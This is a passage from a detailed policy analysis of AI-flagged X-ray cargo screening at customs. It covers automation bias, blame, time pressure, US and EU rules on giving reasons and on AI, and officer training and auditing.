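Experience also gives some protection against bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with simulated AI advice. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up confidence, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the advice was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82 to 46 percent. The experiment measured deference on one occasion, not a loss of skill. But if years of unaided reading gave the senior radiologists their resistance, officers who train and work with flags from their first day may never acquire it.

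People can also learn from software, as they did from the circles in Goh's baggage experiment, but cargo flags mark real contraband too rarely to give officers much practice.

A loss of skill would do the most damage where the software is weak. Suppose the officer's sensitivity at the hypothetical crossing falls from a d′ of 1.5 to 1.0, but she still weighs flags correctly. She would find 61 of the 75 flagged illicit loads instead of 64, but only two or three of the 25 unflagged ones instead of eight. Her needless searches would rise by about a quarter. Managers might not notice for years, because she would still make most of her finds.

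### Who takes the blame when the system fails

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, the blame tends to fall on the nearest human. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that a human operator similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Designers, managers, software and operators share control over such systems, but investigators and the public still focus on the person at the controls. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, where operators had to make sense of confusing machines during an emergency.

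An officer who reads cargo images fits the description quite well. Other people chose the alarm threshold, the staffing and the length of the queue, but the log records the release under her name. DIRVA makes no binding decisions, and the WTO stresses that an analyst always has the final say. This protects traders, but it also means that an analyst can be blamed whenever something goes wrong.

Skitka's report to NASA gives a reason to doubt that blaming individuals would fix much. All but one of the students with the aid followed at least one of its six wrong recommendations, and 23 percent followed all six. If nearly everybody makes the same mistake in the same position, replacing the last person who made it will probably not keep it from happening again.

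The reply to Elish is that organisations can prevent this by telling the operator clearly what she must do and giving her the authority to do it. An officer who knows she must read the whole image, and who may order a search without asking anyone, is not a scapegoat if she is blamed for releasing a truck without looking. The philosophy paper *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* supports part of this reply. It distinguishes people who follow a system's cue, or the absence of one, without consulting readily accessible contrary evidence from people who know of the evidence and follow the system anyway. Failing to look is plausibly negligence by the operator.

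Much depends on how "readily accessible" is interpreted. A texture behind the front cartons is on the officer's screen, but she may need two minutes to find it and have only thirty seconds. A clear duty can make her position worse. If the rulebook says that officers must examine every image in full, and the shift plan makes this impossible, the administration can cite the rule after every miss. The officer then has no defence, whereas before the rule existed she could at least have said that nobody expected her to examine every image in full.

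So the reply succeeds only where duties fit the time and information that officers have. An administration could state how many images an officer should read in an hour and let her hold the queue when it exceeds that. It could also give her a third button beside "release" and "detain", for "not fully read". Some loads would still leave unread on a busy day, but the log would show that management had accepted the risk, and nobody could later mistake haste for a considered clearance. (How far courts would take such a record into account is a matter for the law on reasons and human review.)

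### Thirty seconds for each wagon

A Lithuanian analyst has 30 seconds per wagon, and any other task reduces the time she can spend on the images. Suppose customs requires her to spend one minute writing a reason each time she dismisses a flag. At the false alarm rate in the ACXIS test, about 15 of a train's 60 wagons would carry a flag, and an analyst who weighed the flags correctly would dismiss around ten. Writing the reasons would take about ten minutes, leaving her 20 seconds per wagon to inspect the images. Under the simple model of search time used earlier, her chance of spotting hidden goods in an image would fall from 53 to 39 percent. If she could instead choose from a list of standard reasons in five seconds, she would spend less than a minute on them for the whole train.

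The Tech Policy Press commentary *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* argues that time pressure also makes people rely more on software, as scarce time and productivity targets turn careful review into routine acceptance. The argument is plausible, but one experiment gives it little support. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, interruptions did not significantly change how often people followed wrong software advice or missed a problem the software didn't flag. If anything, people followed wrong advice slightly less often when interrupted. More complex cases had no significant effect on these errors either.

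The prescribing study tested the effect of interruptions, though, not of deadlines. Lithuanian analysts used to face both. Before DIRVA, they often had to interrupt their work when new scans came in, because nobody knew in advance how many vehicles would need a detailed look. Time pressure could also do harm without making officers trust the software more. An officer in a hurry would see less of each load, so she would have less evidence of her own to weigh against a flag or the absence of one.

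American ports are short of staff as well as time, and the staff shortage may get worse. According to Benedict, only 52 of 153 planned scanners were fully operational in February 2025. Demand for people to read the scans should keep growing until CBP finishes installing the rest, which it expected to do in December 2029.

Reading the 17 million scans from fiscal year 2025 at 30 seconds each would take roughly 142,000 hours. That is the work of around 160 people if each reads for four hours a day, 220 days a year. At two minutes per scan, it would take about 640 people. These numbers are small for a national border agency, which suggests that the shortage has a lot to do with how the work is spread. Every portal needs a reader whenever it is open, even if trucks come in bursts.

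CBP's performance measures for the scanners will not show whether officers have enough time to read the images. GAO had criticised the agency for never defining its targets for inspections and examinations. By January 2026 CBP had replaced both with measures of how long the machines are down and how often they break down, alongside the share of time they are available. These measures are reasonable for judging a maintenance contractor, but a portal could meet all of them even if an exhausted officer were clearing each image in five seconds.

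### Reading images away from the border

CBP headquarters is considering regional command centres to remedy the shortage. A central team, like the one in Lithuania, can take scans from whichever port is busy, so nobody sits idle at a quiet port.

The largest study of remote reading took place at an airport and involved no AI flags. *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024) compared screeners at the checkpoint with screeners in a quiet separate room. The data covered two years and 1,706 screeners at one European airport. After removing irregular sessions and people who had worked in only one setting, the researchers analysed 1,482 screeners and 642,035 images into which the system had projected a threat. The same people worked in both places, so differences between the two workforces cannot explain the result.

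At the checkpoint, screeners missed 13.07 percent of the projected threats. In the separate room, their hit rate was 1.14 percentage points higher, which means about 9 percent fewer misses. They were quicker when they found a threat and about 0.6 seconds slower when they missed one.

Latscha and colleagues suggest that noise and impatient passengers distract screeners at the checkpoint. They also suggest that screeners who cannot see the queue may worry less about holding it up and so reject bags more readily. The response times fit this second explanation, but the records contained no false alarms, so the study cannot show whether screeners became better at recognising threats or more willing to reject a bag.

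If remote readers find more only because they feel the burden of a search less, needless unloading at the port will offset part of the gain. The booth officer, who sees the queue, may then resist the referrals. Sharing the decision also makes each officer less clearly responsible for it. The reader can say that the software flagged the load and that the booth officer could have asked more questions, while the booth officer can say that the reader requested the search. An administration that moves its readers would need to tell them the results of their referrals, including searches that find nothing.

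Hit rates fell the longer a screener had been at the screen, and fell faster when the workload was high. The decline was small, roughly 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points for a typical difference in time on task. It was equally steep in both settings, so a quiet room did not prevent it. Screeners worked for up to about 20 minutes before moving to another position, and the analysis left out sessions longer than 25 minutes. A customs reader's hit rate could fall much further over hours at a command centre.

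Differences between screeners were far larger than any of these effects. By the study's estimates, a screener one standard deviation above average would find about 92 percent of projected threats at the checkpoint, compared with about 80 percent for a screener one standard deviation below average. Latscha and colleagues conclude that choosing and training screeners well is more promising than moving them to another room.

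## Giving reasons for a detention and the law on human review

When an officer holds back a truck, the legal step customs has taken determines whether and how soon the trader gets a reason. Customs law uses narrower terms than everyday speech, in which an officer "detains" any load she keeps for a closer look.

| Step | What customs does | What the trader learns | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection for examination | Scans, opens or unloads the goods | Often only that an examination will take place | Very little; in the EU, a right to be present |
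| Detention | Holds the goods while deciding whether they may enter | In the US, a written notice with a specific reason | In the US, a protest if 30 days pass without a decision |
| Refusal of release (in the US, exclusion) | Decides that the goods may not enter | In the EU, the grounds, usually with a chance to reply first | Appeal in the EU; protest and then court in the US |
| Seizure | Takes the goods, often with a view to forfeiture | A formal notice with the legal basis | In the US, a petition for relief; elsewhere, national law |

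A flag on an X-ray image usually leads only to the first step, where the duty to explain is weakest.

International law adds little. Article 5.2 of the Trade Facilitation Agreement, reproduced in the WTO TFA Database's *Measure 5.2*, requires WTO members to inform the carrier or importer promptly when an authority detains declared imports for inspection. The article sets no deadline in days and does not require a reason. *Getting Down to Business*, a guide from the UN trade and development body UNCTAD, notes that the article also does not specify the form of the notice or cover exports. Even a notice without a reason is useful, since an importer who knows about the delay can cut storage costs. The WCO's *Other measures to enhance impartiality non discrimination and transparency* refers to further standards on seizure and detention in the Revised Kyoto Convention, but countries can choose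 not to accept the annex that contains them.

### The American deadlines

Section 1499(c) of title 19 of the U.S. Code (1994) gives customs five working days to release or detain goods after they are presented for examination. Goods not released by then count as detained. After a detention decision, customs has another five working days to send the importer a notice. As of October 2025, according to CustomsMobile, a site that republishes the code, the notice had to state when the detention began, the specific reason for it, how long it was expected to last, what tests or inquiries customs planned, and what information from the importer might speed up the process. These rules do not apply where another agency decides whether the goods may enter.

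Suppose a haulier presents the truck of wardrobes for examination on Monday 1 March 2027. Customs must decide whether to detain the load by Monday 8 March, and if it detains it that day, it has until Monday 15 March to send the notice giving its reason. If customs has made no final decision within 30 days of presentation, by 31 March, the goods count as excluded and the importer can protest. According to Great Lakes Customs Law's *US Customs Detention of Merchandise*, a protest that customs leaves unanswered for another 30 days counts as denied, and the importer can then go to the Court of International Trade, which could be two months after the goods were presented.

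An ordinary search ends long before any detention or review, so an importer whose harmless load was falsely flagged may get the goods back without ever receiving a written reason. The importer still pays to prepare the goods and transport them for the examination, as customs confirmed when it adopted its detention rules (Federal Register, 1999).

The regulation that implements the statute, 19 CFR 151.16, requires the officer who detains the goods to prepare the notice. This could be difficult when someone at a remote command centre reads the scan, because the detaining officer must give a "specific reason" but may have received only a request for a search. According to a 2003 copy on OMB.report, the notice is not a final determination on whether the goods may enter.

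Notices seem to be inadequate even when no software is involved. Great Lakes Customs Law describes them as often delayed or incomplete. Inbound Logistics' *Avoiding Freight Detention and Seizure* reports that they are often vague, and that some importers learn of a seizure only from the formal letter. A law firm that handles detentions has an interest in this complaint, and neither source gives figures.

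Under the rules for suspected counterfeits, a notice can help customs as well as the trader. The current regulations on eCFR, the government's online edition, give the importer seven business days to respond, and customs can use the response in deciding whether the mark is genuine. If customs seizes the goods, it must promptly notify the importer of the right to petition for relief, according to an older copy of the trademark rules on OMB.report. An importer could respond similarly to a notice about a doubtful X-ray image, by sending a packing list or photographs taken during loading.

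### The new European customs code

The EU's new customs code is *Regulation (EU) 2026/2108*, published on EUR-Lex. According to Mondaq's *EU Customs Reform* (2026), it entered into force on 20 September 2026, but most of it applies only from 21 September 2027, and the 2013 code stays in effect until then. The provisions described here come from the Council of the European Union's *Position of the Council at first reading* (2026). Mondaq's *The EU’s Largest Customs Overhaul in Decades is Almost Final* (2026) reports that Parliament gave its final approval after the Council did.

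Customs needs very little justification for a search. Article 63 allows any control the authorities consider necessary, including random ones, and Article 65 lets them require unloading at any time. The importer pays for transport and handling but has the right to attend or send a representative. If officers examine only some of the goods, the result applies to all identical goods in the consignment, though the importer can ask for a further examination.

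Under Articles 8 and 13, before customs makes a decision that adversely affects someone, it must tell that person its grounds and give them a chance to respond. The final decision must set out the grounds and mention the right of appeal. Customs can skip this hearing if a threat to safety, health or public finances requires it, or if a hearing would prejudice a fraud investigation, but the decision must still state its grounds. An importer can appeal in at least two stages, but an appeal does not normally suspend the decision.

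It is unclear whether choosing a container for a search is a decision of this kind. The code defines a "customs decision" as an act that rules on a particular case and has legal effects for the people concerned. An importer could argue that having to unload a container at its own expense is a legal effect. Customs could reply that the code has a separate term, "control decision", for deciding whether to carry out a control, and that a hearing before each search would warn smugglers. The customs reading seems to fit the code better, but no court has ruled on these provisions, which don't yet apply.

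The law is clearer on refusing release. Under the code's recitals, which explain its purpose, customs should refuse release where it has evidence that the goods do not comply with the law. A flag that is right less than 1 percent of the time can justify a search, but it is very weak evidence for a refusal. The officer would need to add what she saw in the image or what the search team found.

Release requires no such evidence and may not involve an officer, because goods that customs has not selected for a control within a reasonable period count as released. If software influences that selection, an unflagged load could enter the EU without anyone looking at its image or making a decision about it. According to the recitals, release for free circulation is not proof that the goods comply.

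Article 60 of the code requires customs to record risk signals, control decisions and control results, both in the operational process concerned and in a new EU data hub. A "risk signal" is an indication of possible risk from automated processing of data, and the definition of data includes visual recordings, so a box that the software draws on an X-ray image appears to qualify. An auditor should then be able to see what the software flagged and what customs did about it, but the article does not require customs to record how the officer read the image.

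National customs administrations must explain to the new EU Customs Authority why they did not follow a "control recommendation". A recommendation is an authority's conclusion, not a raw flag, so an officer who dismisses a box on her screen does not trigger this duty. But if an administration automatically turned every high score into a recommendation, it would in effect demand reasons only for overrides, which would create the pressure to agree described in the previous section.

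### Whether the AI Act reaches cargo flags

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act addresses over-reliance by requiring developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. The customs code uses the AI Act's definition of an AI system when it describes risk analysis, so software trained to flag scans almost certainly counts as AI under both laws. But Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, and the law enforcement and border control entries in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, are mostly about people.

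| What the software is for | High-risk? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Finding cigarettes, drugs or weapons in freight | Very probably not | The two entries do not cover the detection of goods |
| Finding people hidden in a truck | Probably | Border control entry on detecting natural persons |
| Scoring a driver's risk from the scan and personal history | Probably | Entries on assessing or profiling individuals |
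| Judging whether a scan is reliable evidence for a prosecution | Probably | Law enforcement entry on the reliability of evidence |

Recital 59 of the Act supports the first row because it excludes AI used in customs authorities' administrative proceedings from the high-risk law enforcement category. Even if looking for cocaine is closer to criminal investigation than to administration, the software would fall into that category only if it matched one of the listed purposes, and finding drugs in a container is not one of them. A flag that only shows an officer where to look is hard to describe as an evaluation of evidence.

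Anomaly detectors are harder to classify under the Act because they can flag a person hidden behind the front cartons as well as a stack of cigarettes. The Act classifies systems by their intended purpose, so the result depends heavily on the purpose stated in the developer's documents. A customs administration that buys a detector for goods and then uses it to look for stowaways may have changed the detector's legal category.

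An amendment postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Even the systems in the lower rows of the table therefore have more than a year before Article 14 applies to them.

An administration could voluntarily adopt Article 14 for its cargo software. Letting officers override the software would probably help more than making them aware of automation bias, since Skitka's students made just as many errors when she told them to check every recommendation.

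### Why data protection seldom helps a freight company

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives individuals a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. The GDPR protects natural persons, so a company cannot use this right to contest the search of its container.

A family shipping its household goods or a sole trader might be able to claim a right to human review of a detention. They would have to show that the decision was based solely on automated processing and had legal or similarly significant effects. A two-hour delay may not be significant enough.

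The rules on automated decisions may still apply to customs when an officer orders the detention. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the SCHUFA case, which concerned credit scores, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient draws strongly on it. If officers almost always followed the software's score, a family could argue that the software had made the decision. Customs would then have to show that a law authorised this and protected the family's interests. The new customs code also lets authorities restrict individuals' data rights where exercising them would jeopardise risk analysis or controls, so even a family with a good claim might not see the score.

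### High-impact AI in the United States

The nearest American equivalent to the high-risk category is "high-impact" AI, defined in White House memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025. An AI use is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the operators, and provide human oversight and a route for appeals. The memorandum gave agencies a year to comply.

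Whether cargo software counts as high-impact depends largely on how officers use it. A flag that prompts an officer to look longer is not a principal basis for a decision. If flagged trucks go straight to search, the flag is the basis for the search, but an agency could argue that a short delay to freight is not a significant effect. There is a stronger case for calling automatic clearance high-impact, because the software's output alone could let a weapon through, and the memorandum covers effects on public safety. This risk is easy to overlook because the usual concern is wrongly accusing someone, and the members of the public affected by a missed weapon never appear at the port to complain.

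The Department of Homeland Security, CBP's parent department, publishes an inventory of its AI uses that includes this classification. An entry for a cargo-image tool is informative only if it describes the actual procedure. CBP would need to reassess a tool it classified while officers were reading every image if it later let the tool clear empty trailers without an officer viewing the images.

These duties are also less secure than the European ones, because a later administration can replace a memorandum without Congress's approval and an importer generally cannot sue to enforce one.

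### Two decision records

For most flagged freight, then, neither customs law nor AI law guarantees a written explanation of why someone searched it. The officer's own record has to provide one. Here are two invented records for the truck of wardrobes, on which the software has drawn its box in the wrong place. The first only repeats the score:

> Software score 81, above threshold. Anomaly marked at front wall. Image reviewed. Refer for examination.

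The second records what the officer saw, what she compared it with and what she concluded:

> The load is declared as flat-pack wardrobes. The software marked the front wall, but the marked object looks like a steel bracket, and there is a matching one on the opposite side. Separately, the cartons in rows 4 to 7 have a fine, repeating texture that does not appear in rows 1 to 3 or in an earlier scan of the same product. The floor under row 9 is too dark to read. The load may include undeclared cigarettes. Officers should open cartons in row 5, then check the floor under row 9.

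An officer could have written the first record, including "Image reviewed", without opening the image. It would also send the search team to the wrong place. The second record directs the team to row 5 and shows that the officer was not relying on the flag. She also notes that she could not see the floor, so nobody will later assume it was clear.

A record of a release should follow the same pattern. "No flag, released" does not show whether anyone looked at the image. "Texture uniform and consistent with chipboard, floor visible throughout, no flag" takes little longer to read, and a later reviewer can check it against the stored image.

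A detailed record doesn't prove that the officer reasoned this way. She might have decided to detain the truck as soon as she saw the box and then looked for something to write down. The risk is greater if the form fills in the software's explanation for her, because she can then submit a specific-sounding reason that is not her own. The form should keep the software's output in one field and leave a separate one blank for the officer's observations.

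Recording reasons would take considerable but not prohibitive time. At the hypothetical crossing, an officer who uses the flags well detains about 10,000 of every 100,000 trucks. Writing for one minute about each detention would take 167 hours, and choosing a standard reason for each of the other 90,000 trucks, at five seconds apiece, would take another 125. Reading all the images at 30 seconds each takes 833 hours, so the records would add about a third to the work. An administration that cannot spare that much time could ask for full records on only a random sample of releases, but it should ask for the same detail whether or not the officer agreed with the software.

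### What to tell the trader

The importer should not receive the full record, because it shows that the officer could not read the floor under row 9, and a smuggler would like to know that. But giving no explanation also does harm, nearly all of it to honest traders. At the same crossing, officers make one find in about 139 searches, so about 138 of every 139 explanations would go to someone with a harmless load.

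A notice can explain what is in doubt without describing how it was detected. For the wardrobes, it might read: "Part of the load does not appear to match the declared goods. We will open some cartons. A packing list or photographs taken during loading may shorten the examination." An honest importer can respond with those records, while a smuggler learns only that something in the image looked wrong, which the search would already have suggested.

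The score is much more dangerous to disclose. Suppose a gang sends the same cigarettes in three kinds of packing and customs opens all three loads. The gang learns very little about which packing is best from the openings alone, but if the notices give scores of 91, 84 and 62, it knows that the third hid the cigarettes best and can work on improving it. Customs should also withhold the alarm threshold, the list of goods that the software can detect, and the parts of the image that it reads poorly.

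If customs told traders when a search was random, a smuggler caught that way would know that the software had probably missed the load and that the packing was worth using again. Using the same neutral wording for random and targeted searches would prevent this. Neutral wording is harder to maintain once American customs formally detains the goods, because the notice must then give a specific reason.

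Importers can sometimes get more information by asking for it or going to court. Section 1499(c) entitles them to ask for the results of tests on their goods and a description of the method, but not if customs developed the method for enforcement purposes. It is debatable whether an X-ray scan is a "test" in this sense, and customs would probably invoke the exception for its own image software. In the EU, Article 23 of the new code protects confidential data but permits disclosure where the law requires or authorises it, particularly for legal proceedings. If national procedure allows it, a judge could then examine the image and the officer's record without the importer receiving a copy of either. The importer would have to rely on the judge to notice a bad reason, which the judge could do only if the officer had recorded the reason.

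## Training officers and auditing their decisions

A supervisor can use an officer's written reason to check one decision. To find out whether officers use the software well in general, an administration needs images and loads whose contents it knows regardless of what the officer decided. It needs the same material for training, because officers learn little from practice images unless someone can tell them the right answer.

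### Practice with cargo images

In computer-based training, a program shows the officer an image, records her answer and tells her whether it was right. Bracceschi calls the training adaptive if the program chooses later images based on how the trainee did on earlier ones. CASRA's *The Customs X-Ray Simulator* describes a version for customs in which officers can compare the X-ray image with a photograph of the load after each answer. Managers can also group the images by hiding place, so if smugglers at one crossing start using the cooling units of refrigerated trucks, officers there can practise on images of those units.

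Michel, Mendes and colleagues (2014) found in *Increasing X-ray image interpretation competency of cargo security screeners*, mentioned earlier, that weekly training improved cargo screeners' detection and speed. In a 2020 study described in CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), more than 100 people from organisations on several continents took a test of 160 cargo images, half of which contained a bomb. CASRA then randomly assigned them to train or not. Those who trained did so for 10.9 hours on average, and their hits rose by 8 percent while their false alarms fell by 6 percent. If they had only become more cautious, their false alarms would have risen along with their hits, so the training seems to have improved their ability to tell bombs from harmless goods. However, CASRA does not report how the untrained group did when it retook the test, so part of the gain may come from having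 seen the test before. The participants were also looking for bombs in air freight, and learning to spot cigarettes behind a row of cartons may be harder.

At 30 seconds per scan, 160 people could read all of CBP's scans. Eleven hours for each of them would total 1,760 hours, or only about 1.2 percent of their yearly reading time.

The 2020 study also tried out three short modules, two of which are especially relevant to customs. In one, participants checked whether the image matched the air waybill. People with more screening experience did not do significantly better at this, which CASRA thinks may be because the waybills were too simple. Yet some participants found certain waybills very difficult because the declared goods looked much like the actual contents. Comparing a load with its papers is a large part of a customs officer's job, so it deserves its own practice. In the other module,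 participants could send cargo for further inspection because something in it blocked the X-rays, which teaches officers that it is acceptable to say they could not read part of an image.

Officers should also practise recognising harmless objects. CASRA's *Science & Security March 2017* (2017) reports an experiment in which 15 airport screeners named everyday objects in X-ray images of bags. They got between 54 and 96 percent right, and those who did better raised fewer false alarms in a separate screening test. This evidence is weak, because the sample was small and the experiment could not show whether knowing the objects caused the difference. But customs administrations could act on it cheaply by building a library of images from their own false alarms. Each fruitless search leaves them with an X-ray image of something that looked suspicious and a chance to photograph what it really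 was, such as steel brackets, old repairs or oddly packed furniture.

Training can't make everyone equally good at reading cargo images. In the 2020 study, people's scores on a test of general object recognition strongly predicted how well they read cargo images. The test used 256 black-and-white images, shown for four seconds each. An administration could use such a test to choose whom to train as image readers.

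### Rehearsing the software's failures

Officers should know how often the software is wrong, in a form they can use. At the hypothetical crossing, they would need to know that the software misses one illicit load in four, that about 3 in 1,000 flagged trucks carry contraband, and that about 3 in 10,000 unflagged trucks do. The administration has to give separate figures for each detector and update them when it changes the alarm threshold.

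Knowing the software's error rates is not enough. The airport screeners who looked for bombs in electronic devices knew them and still cleared about half of the bombs the software had flagged.

An experiment from 2008 suggests that people learn more from experiencing a failure than from hearing that one may occur. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had engineering students supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An aid announced faults, diagnosed them and recommended repairs. The experimenters warned all the students that the aid could fail. For about half of them, it also failed to announce two of the ten faults during training.

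In the test that followed, the aid first worked correctly and then missed a fault. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80 percent also overlooked this fault, compared with 18 percent of those who had experienced misses in training. When the aid missed another fault later in the test, 22 percent of the first group and 18 percent of the second overlooked it, apparently because the first group had learned from the earlier miss.

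The training did not reduce the opposite error, which is following a wrong diagnosis. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the test, about three-quarters of the students followed it, regardless of group. Bahner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with the reverse result, in which wrong diagnoses during training made people check later diagnoses more carefully but did not make them more watchful when the aid reported no fault.

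In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey confirmed that experiencing wrong advice helps people resist it. In a similar simulation with 88 students, 4.5 percent of those who had already seen the aid give one wrong diagnosis followed its wrong diagnosis at the end of the experiment, compared with 20.4 percent of those who had not. It made no significant difference whether the aid had given 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in between.

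A customs course should therefore include practice images in which the software flags something harmless and others in which it misses contraband. The misses matter more, because officers routinely see wrong flags but almost never learn that an unflagged truck carried contraband. The course should also include correct flags of the kind officers tend to dismiss, since officers seldom learn on the job that a flag they dismissed was right. If the course showed only the software's failures, officers could come to trust it less than its accuracy warrants.

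Parasuraman and Manzey are more pessimistic about training. In their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, they conclude that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and that it affects experts as well as novices. The two experiments are largely consistent with this, because rehearsal reduced errors but did not eliminate them. They also tested people within hours of the rehearsal, whereas an officer may go months without another one, so it would be sensible to repeat the exercise regularly.

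People can also make errors after checking the relevant information. In the 2010 experiment, 11 of the 88 students followed the wrong diagnosis, and five of those 11 had looked at all the information they needed to reject it. Four of the five seem not to have taken it in. Officers could likewise open every part of an image without taking it in, so a training exercise should also ask them to name the marked object or describe the load behind it.

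### Programmes in Australia and Chile

Two border agencies have recently expanded their image training, according to interviews in CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 34*. Neither has published evidence that its officers now detect more.

Australia's agriculture department screens passengers' baggage and international mail for plants, animals and food that could bring in pests or disease. New officers get a short course in reading images, but later training varies from place to place. In September 2025 the department began piloting a national programme in which officers work through new images over three months and can comment on each one. The department plans to follow the training with an annual test. The Inspector-General of Biosecurity, an independent reviewer, had recommended that officers renew their accreditation in image analysis every year. The pilot had run for only a few weeks at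 the time of the interview, and it does not cover freight containers.

Chilean customs adopted simulator training in 2024 and renewed its access for several years in 2025. Its earlier in-house courses had not covered future and international threats enough. Officers had reservations about the simulator at first because customs had never used simulation in training, but they later accepted it. The agency reports better-motivated staff and noticeable progress, but gives no figures for detection or reading time.

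Both agencies are customers of CASRA, which conducted the interviews. CASRA also produced much of the research on X-ray screening. It has a conflict of interest in the 2020 study, as it did in the ACXIS test, because it sells the training software that the study evaluated. Its product page, *X-Ray Tutor 3*, presents the software as highly effective. An administration about to buy training should want evidence from a source that does not sell it.

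It could produce that evidence itself. If it cannot train all officers at once, it could draw lots to decide who starts now and who starts in four months, then test both groups just before the second group begins. The comparison would cost little more than the test.

### Inserting contraband into real scans

Threat image projection inserts images of contraband into some scans without telling the officer which ones, so she practices and is tested during ordinary work. After she decides, the system reveals any inserted image. She must then judge the original scan, since the truck may carry real contraband.

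At airports, the technique raises the share of bags that appear to contain a prohibited item to about 2 to 4 percent, according to CASRA. If customs inserted images of contraband into 2 percent of scans at the hypothetical crossing, an officer who reads 200 scans a day would see four inserted images a day but only one real illicit load a week, a ratio of about 20 to 1. The system must therefore reveal each inserted image promptly, or officers might start to assume that anything suspicious is a test.

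The multiplication rule that combines the images does not guarantee a realistic result. The X-ray beam magnifies objects near its source, so a stored image may be the wrong size for its new position. A package scanned on its own may look too sharp inside a dense load, where few X-rays reach the detector. The computer can also place cigarettes in a space that the wardrobes already fill, whereas a smuggler would have to remove some of the wardrobe cartons to make room.

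Officers could learn to spot flaws in how threats were inserted into images, instead of learning to spot contraband, and their scores would rise without any benefit at the border. An administration can check for this by showing officers 50 pairs of images, each with one genuine seizure and one inserted threat, and asking which image has the inserted threat. An officer who guesses will get about 25 right and has a 3 percent chance of getting 32 or more. In the ACXIS project, customs officers reviewed the quality of the images with inserted threats, and the researchers excluded those officers from the test.

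The computer has to insert the image of contraband before the flagging software analyses the scan. Otherwise, every inserted threat would appear without a flag, and officers would come to think that the software misses every threat. Even with the correct order, the software may react to traces left by merging the two images, so its hit rate on inserted threats may differ from its hit rate on real ones.

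Hit rates from threat image projection also don't measure false alarms. An officer who detained every truck would have a perfect hit rate, so a fair test needs harmless images too.

### A test with 200 images

An administration can use 200 images to distinguish the main ways officers misuse flags. The images form four groups of 50: illicit goods that the software correctly flags, harmless loads that it flags, illicit loads that it fails to flag, and harmless loads that it leaves unflagged.

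The table gives invented results for four officers. The first uses flags about as well as the ideal officer in the earlier calculations. The last two columns apply each officer's results to live traffic at the hypothetical crossing, where 1 truck in 1,000 is illicit.

| Officer | Illicit, flagged: detained of 50 | Illicit, unflagged: detained of 50 | Harmless, flagged: detained of 50 | Harmless, unflagged: detained of 50 | Override rate in live traffic | Illicit loads found per 100 |
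|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses flags well | 42 | 17 | 16 | 1 | 18.5% | 72 |
| Relies too much on the absence of a flag | 42 | 4 | 16 | 1 | 18.5% | 65 |
| Dismisses too many correct flags | 25 | 17 | 16 | 1 | 18.5% | 46 |
| Accepts nearly every flag | 49 | 17 | 45 | 1 | 4% | 82 |

The first three officers have the same override rate in live traffic, although one of them finds far less contraband than the others. Since 999 of every 1,000 trucks are harmless, the override rate depends almost entirely on how an officer treats harmless loads. A manager who saw only the override rate could not tell whether an officer was relying on the AI too much, using it too little, or judging well.

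The fourth officer does stand out. She finds the most contraband, but with about 24,000 needless searches per 100,000 trucks, compared with 9,500 for the first officer. Even so, a low override rate does not prove that an officer accepts flags blindly. If better software cut the false alarm rate from 25 to 5 percent and the first officer treated each flag as before, her override rate would fall to about 5 percent because she would have fewer wrong flags to dismiss.

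Poor results in one group of images may also mean that those images are hard. Contraband that the software misses is probably hard for people to see too. To allow for this, half of the officers should read each image with the software's output hidden. If officers without the output detain 30 of the 50 unflagged illicit loads, the second officer in the table, who detains only 4, is relying on the absence of a flag. If officers without the output detain only 5, she needs training in what that contraband looks like, and a different display would not help her much.

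Officers taking a test in which half the loads are illicit will probably detain more loads than they do at work. The administration could avoid this by spreading the test images over ordinary shifts. At four inserted threats a day, an officer would see all 100 illicit images in 25 working days. The harmless images can be 100 ordinary scans, half of them flagged. Even if nobody had searched those 100 loads, the chance that at least one was illicit would be only about 15 percent.

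With 50 images in a group, an officer's score is uncertain by up to 14 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to distinguish 42 correct detentions from 25, but not from 38. Managers should therefore use individual results to decide who needs more practice, and pool many officers' results before judging the software or the display.

The four groups do not include miscues. To test for them, the administration would need another set of images, each with a wrong flag in one place and contraband in another, and officers would have to click on what they had found. Otherwise, an officer who detained a truck because of a flag on a harmless bracket would get credit for finding cigarettes hidden elsewhere in it.

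### Why search results hide misses

A test with inserted contraband covers only the hiding places that customs already knows. For others, administrations usually rely on search results, which show how often detained cargo is illicit but not how much illicit cargo they released. In the earlier example, an officer who used flags well made 72 finds in about 10,000 searches and released 28 illicit loads. If smugglers sent another 100 loads using a hiding place that neither she nor the software could detect, the records would still show 72 finds in about 10,000 searches, but customs would be catching 36 percent of the contraband instead of 72 percent.

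Search results can also mislead an administration about where contraband is hidden. Suppose smugglers hide 100 loads a year in the structure of trucks and 100 in the freight, and customs finds 70 in the structure and 20 in the freight. Its records suggest that 78 percent of contraband travels in the structure, so it retrains the software on these finds and tells officers to concentrate on walls and floors. The next year smugglers divide their loads the same way, and customs finds 80 in the structure and 10 in the freight. The total is still 90, but the structure's share of finds has risen to 89 percent, which seems to confirm the new policy.

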